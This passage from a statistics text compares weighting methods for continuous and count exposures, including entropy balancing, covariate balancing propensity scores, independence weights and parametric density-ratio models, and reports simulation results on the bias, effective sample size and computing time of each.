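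With other data, variables may still be strongly dependent when their correlation is zero. *Entropy Balancing for Continuous Treatments* (Tübbicke, 2021) reports strong curved relationships between smoking and people's characteristics in survey data after the weights had removed every correlation. The remedy is to make the squares and cubes uncorrelated too. *Nonparametric Estimation of Population Average Dose-Response Curves using Entropy Balancing Weights* (Vegetabile, Griffin and colleagues, 2020) reports that two or three powers of each continuous variable worked adequately in simulations. Each added condition tends to lower the effective sample size, so the number of powers is the main setting to tune.

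Large weights are easier to limit here than with a density estimate. Tübbicke suggests capping any weight above 1–2% of the total and running the program again with the capped weights as the starting point. The second run removes the correlation that the capping reintroduced.

Sometimes no weights meet all the conditions. Vegetabile and colleagues' software returns weights even then, so the analyst has to check that the correlations are zero. Conditions that can't all be met should be less common in reweighing, where a single attribute and outcome need only a few conditions, than in studies with dozens of confounders.

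These weights would also do very well on the test that Xi and Yu used, because the score depends mainly on how well the weights remove the correlation between A and Y.

A related method, the covariate balancing propensity score, has a parametric and a non-parametric version. The parametric version assumes a normal model for the exposure and adjusts the model's coefficients until the weighted correlations are zero. The non-parametric version does not assume such a model. Like entropy balancing, it looks for weights close to equal, but it measures closeness differently.

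### Independence weights

Huling and colleagues avoid the choice of powers by minimising dependence of every kind. Their objective is the measure described earlier as a check on finished weights. For one attribute and one outcome it is

D(w) = (1/n²) Σₖ Σₗ wₖ wₗ uₖₗ vₖₗ + E(A) + E(Y)

and the program finds the weights that make it smallest, provided that no weight is negative and they sum to n.

**The first term is the weighted distance covariance.** Here uₖₗ and vₖₗ are the distances between people k and l on A and on Y, adjusted for average distances as in that check. The term is large when people who are unusually far apart on A also tend to be unusually far apart on Y.

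**The other two terms keep the distributions of A and Y as they were.** For A, the term is

E(A) = (1/n²) Σₖ Σₗ (2wₖ − wₖwₗ − 1) |aₖ − aₗ|

This is twice the average distance between a weighted and an unweighted person, minus the average distance between two weighted people, minus the average distance between two unweighted people. It is zero only if weighting leaves the distribution of A unchanged.

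The analyst doesn't have to choose a bandwidth, but the units still matter. Recording age in months instead of years multiplies the first two terms by 12 but doesn't change E(Y), so the optimisation would put less emphasis on preserving the distribution of Y. Standardising both variables avoids this. The analyst can also add a penalty, λ Σ wᵢ² / n², which is λ divided by the effective sample size. Huling and colleagues omitted it from their experiments because the weights were already stable.

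They prove that the unpenalised weights make the variables independent as the sample grows, if both variables have finite means. For the penalised weights, the proof also needs the true weights to have a finite mean square, which in the normal example means a correlation below 0.5. Neither result implies that an individual's weight approaches the true weight. A weight can be exactly zero, which removes that person from training.

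Huling and colleagues' main simulation combines the smoking histories and 18 background variables of 9,368 people from a US survey with simulated medical costs. The table gives the error in the estimated effect of smoking for two sample sizes.

| Weights | 200 people | 3,200 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 11.5 |
| Normal model of smoking | 29.2 | 24.4 |
| Gamma model of smoking | 19.3 | 11.2 |
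| Covariate balancing propensity score, parametric | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Entropy balancing, first powers | 17.9 | 9.5 |
| Entropy balancing, with squares | 25.1 | 9.2 |
| Independence weights | 8.4 | 3.4 |

Independence weights had less than half the error of every other method in the table, with one exception. The gap was smaller when they were compared with using no weights in a sample of 200 people. Huling and colleagues were testing their own method, but the margin is large. Much of it may come from the method's ability to handle 18 variables at once, an advantage that would shrink with a single outcome.

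### A parametric model of A given Y

The simplest method is to assume a formula for each density, which leaves no smoothing parameter to choose. Since the weight equals p(a) / p(a | y), an analyst can regress A on Y, treat the errors as normal with constant variance, and divide a normal density for A by the resulting normal density for A given Y.

If the formula is right, this method is hard to improve on. In the normal example the formula is exactly right, and the weight depends on a few numbers estimated from the whole sample. With 997 people, the standard error of a correlation of 0.4 is about 0.027. Lowering or raising the correlation by that much changes the weight at (2, −2) from 13.2 to 10 or 18. By contrast, the kernel estimate of the joint density at that point, with a bandwidth of 0.2, had a sampling error of 230%.

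If the formula is wrong, more data doesn't help. When the sample in the smoking simulation grew from 100 to 3,200 people, the average bias rose from 10.1 to 22.6 with the normal model and stayed near 11 with no weights.

Boosted models make the regression more flexible by replacing the straight line with a sum of small decision trees, but the usual version still assumes normal errors with a constant spread. The analyst can instead model Y given A, because p(y) / p(y | a) is the same ratio. This is the better choice if, for example, A is a share with many zeros and the logarithm of Y is roughly normal at each value of A. Plotting the errors against the predictor shows whether their spread and shape are constant.

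### Five methods on count data

Danka, Bone and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Probability Weighting of Count Exposures in the Presence of Missing Data*, compared several of these approaches on an exposure that takes only whole numbers. They simulated 2,000 datasets of 5,000 people, with a count of 0 to 10 distress symptoms, three confounders and a later illness. Each extra symptom raised the risk of illness by 10%. The counts followed either a Poisson distribution or a negative binomial distribution, which is more spread out.

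The table gives the bias as a percentage of the true effect, which they measured as the logarithm of the risk ratio.

| Weights | Negative binomial | Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 63.3% |
| Bins | −1.0% | −1.5% |
| Covariate balancing propensity score, parametric | −2.2% | −1.5% |
| Boosted model | −1.0% | −0.1% |
| Independence weights | −1.3% | −1.4% |
| Covariate balancing propensity score, non-parametric | −15.2% | −26.1% |

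Four of the five methods removed nearly all the bias. The non-parametric balancing method failed because of extreme weights, even though it is designed to keep weights close to equal. With Poisson counts, its effective sample size averaged 1,675 out of 5,000 and fell to 453 or less in one dataset in twenty. One possible reason is that its weights are reciprocals, which become very large when a denominator is close to zero, whereas the weights from entropy balancing are exponentials.

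Capping the weights at the 99th percentile didn't fix the method's bias. With Poisson counts, its bias went from −26% to +20%, and the bias of the other four methods rose to between 6% and 8%.

The good results come from a mild test. With negative binomial counts, bins, boosting and parametric balancing kept an effective sample size above 4,600, so nearly equal weights were enough. An effective sample size that high corresponds to a correlation between 0.2 and 0.3 in the normal example. Independence weights had the same low bias but less precision, with an effective sample size of 3,639. As in the Montreal study of simulated births, the bin weights came from a regression model rather than a grid of cells.

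Computing time differed far more than bias did. Parametric balancing took 0.05 seconds per dataset, and bins took about four times as long. Danka and colleagues report that independence weights took 1,285 times as long as bins, because the program has to compare every pair of people and then solve for all 5,000 weights together.
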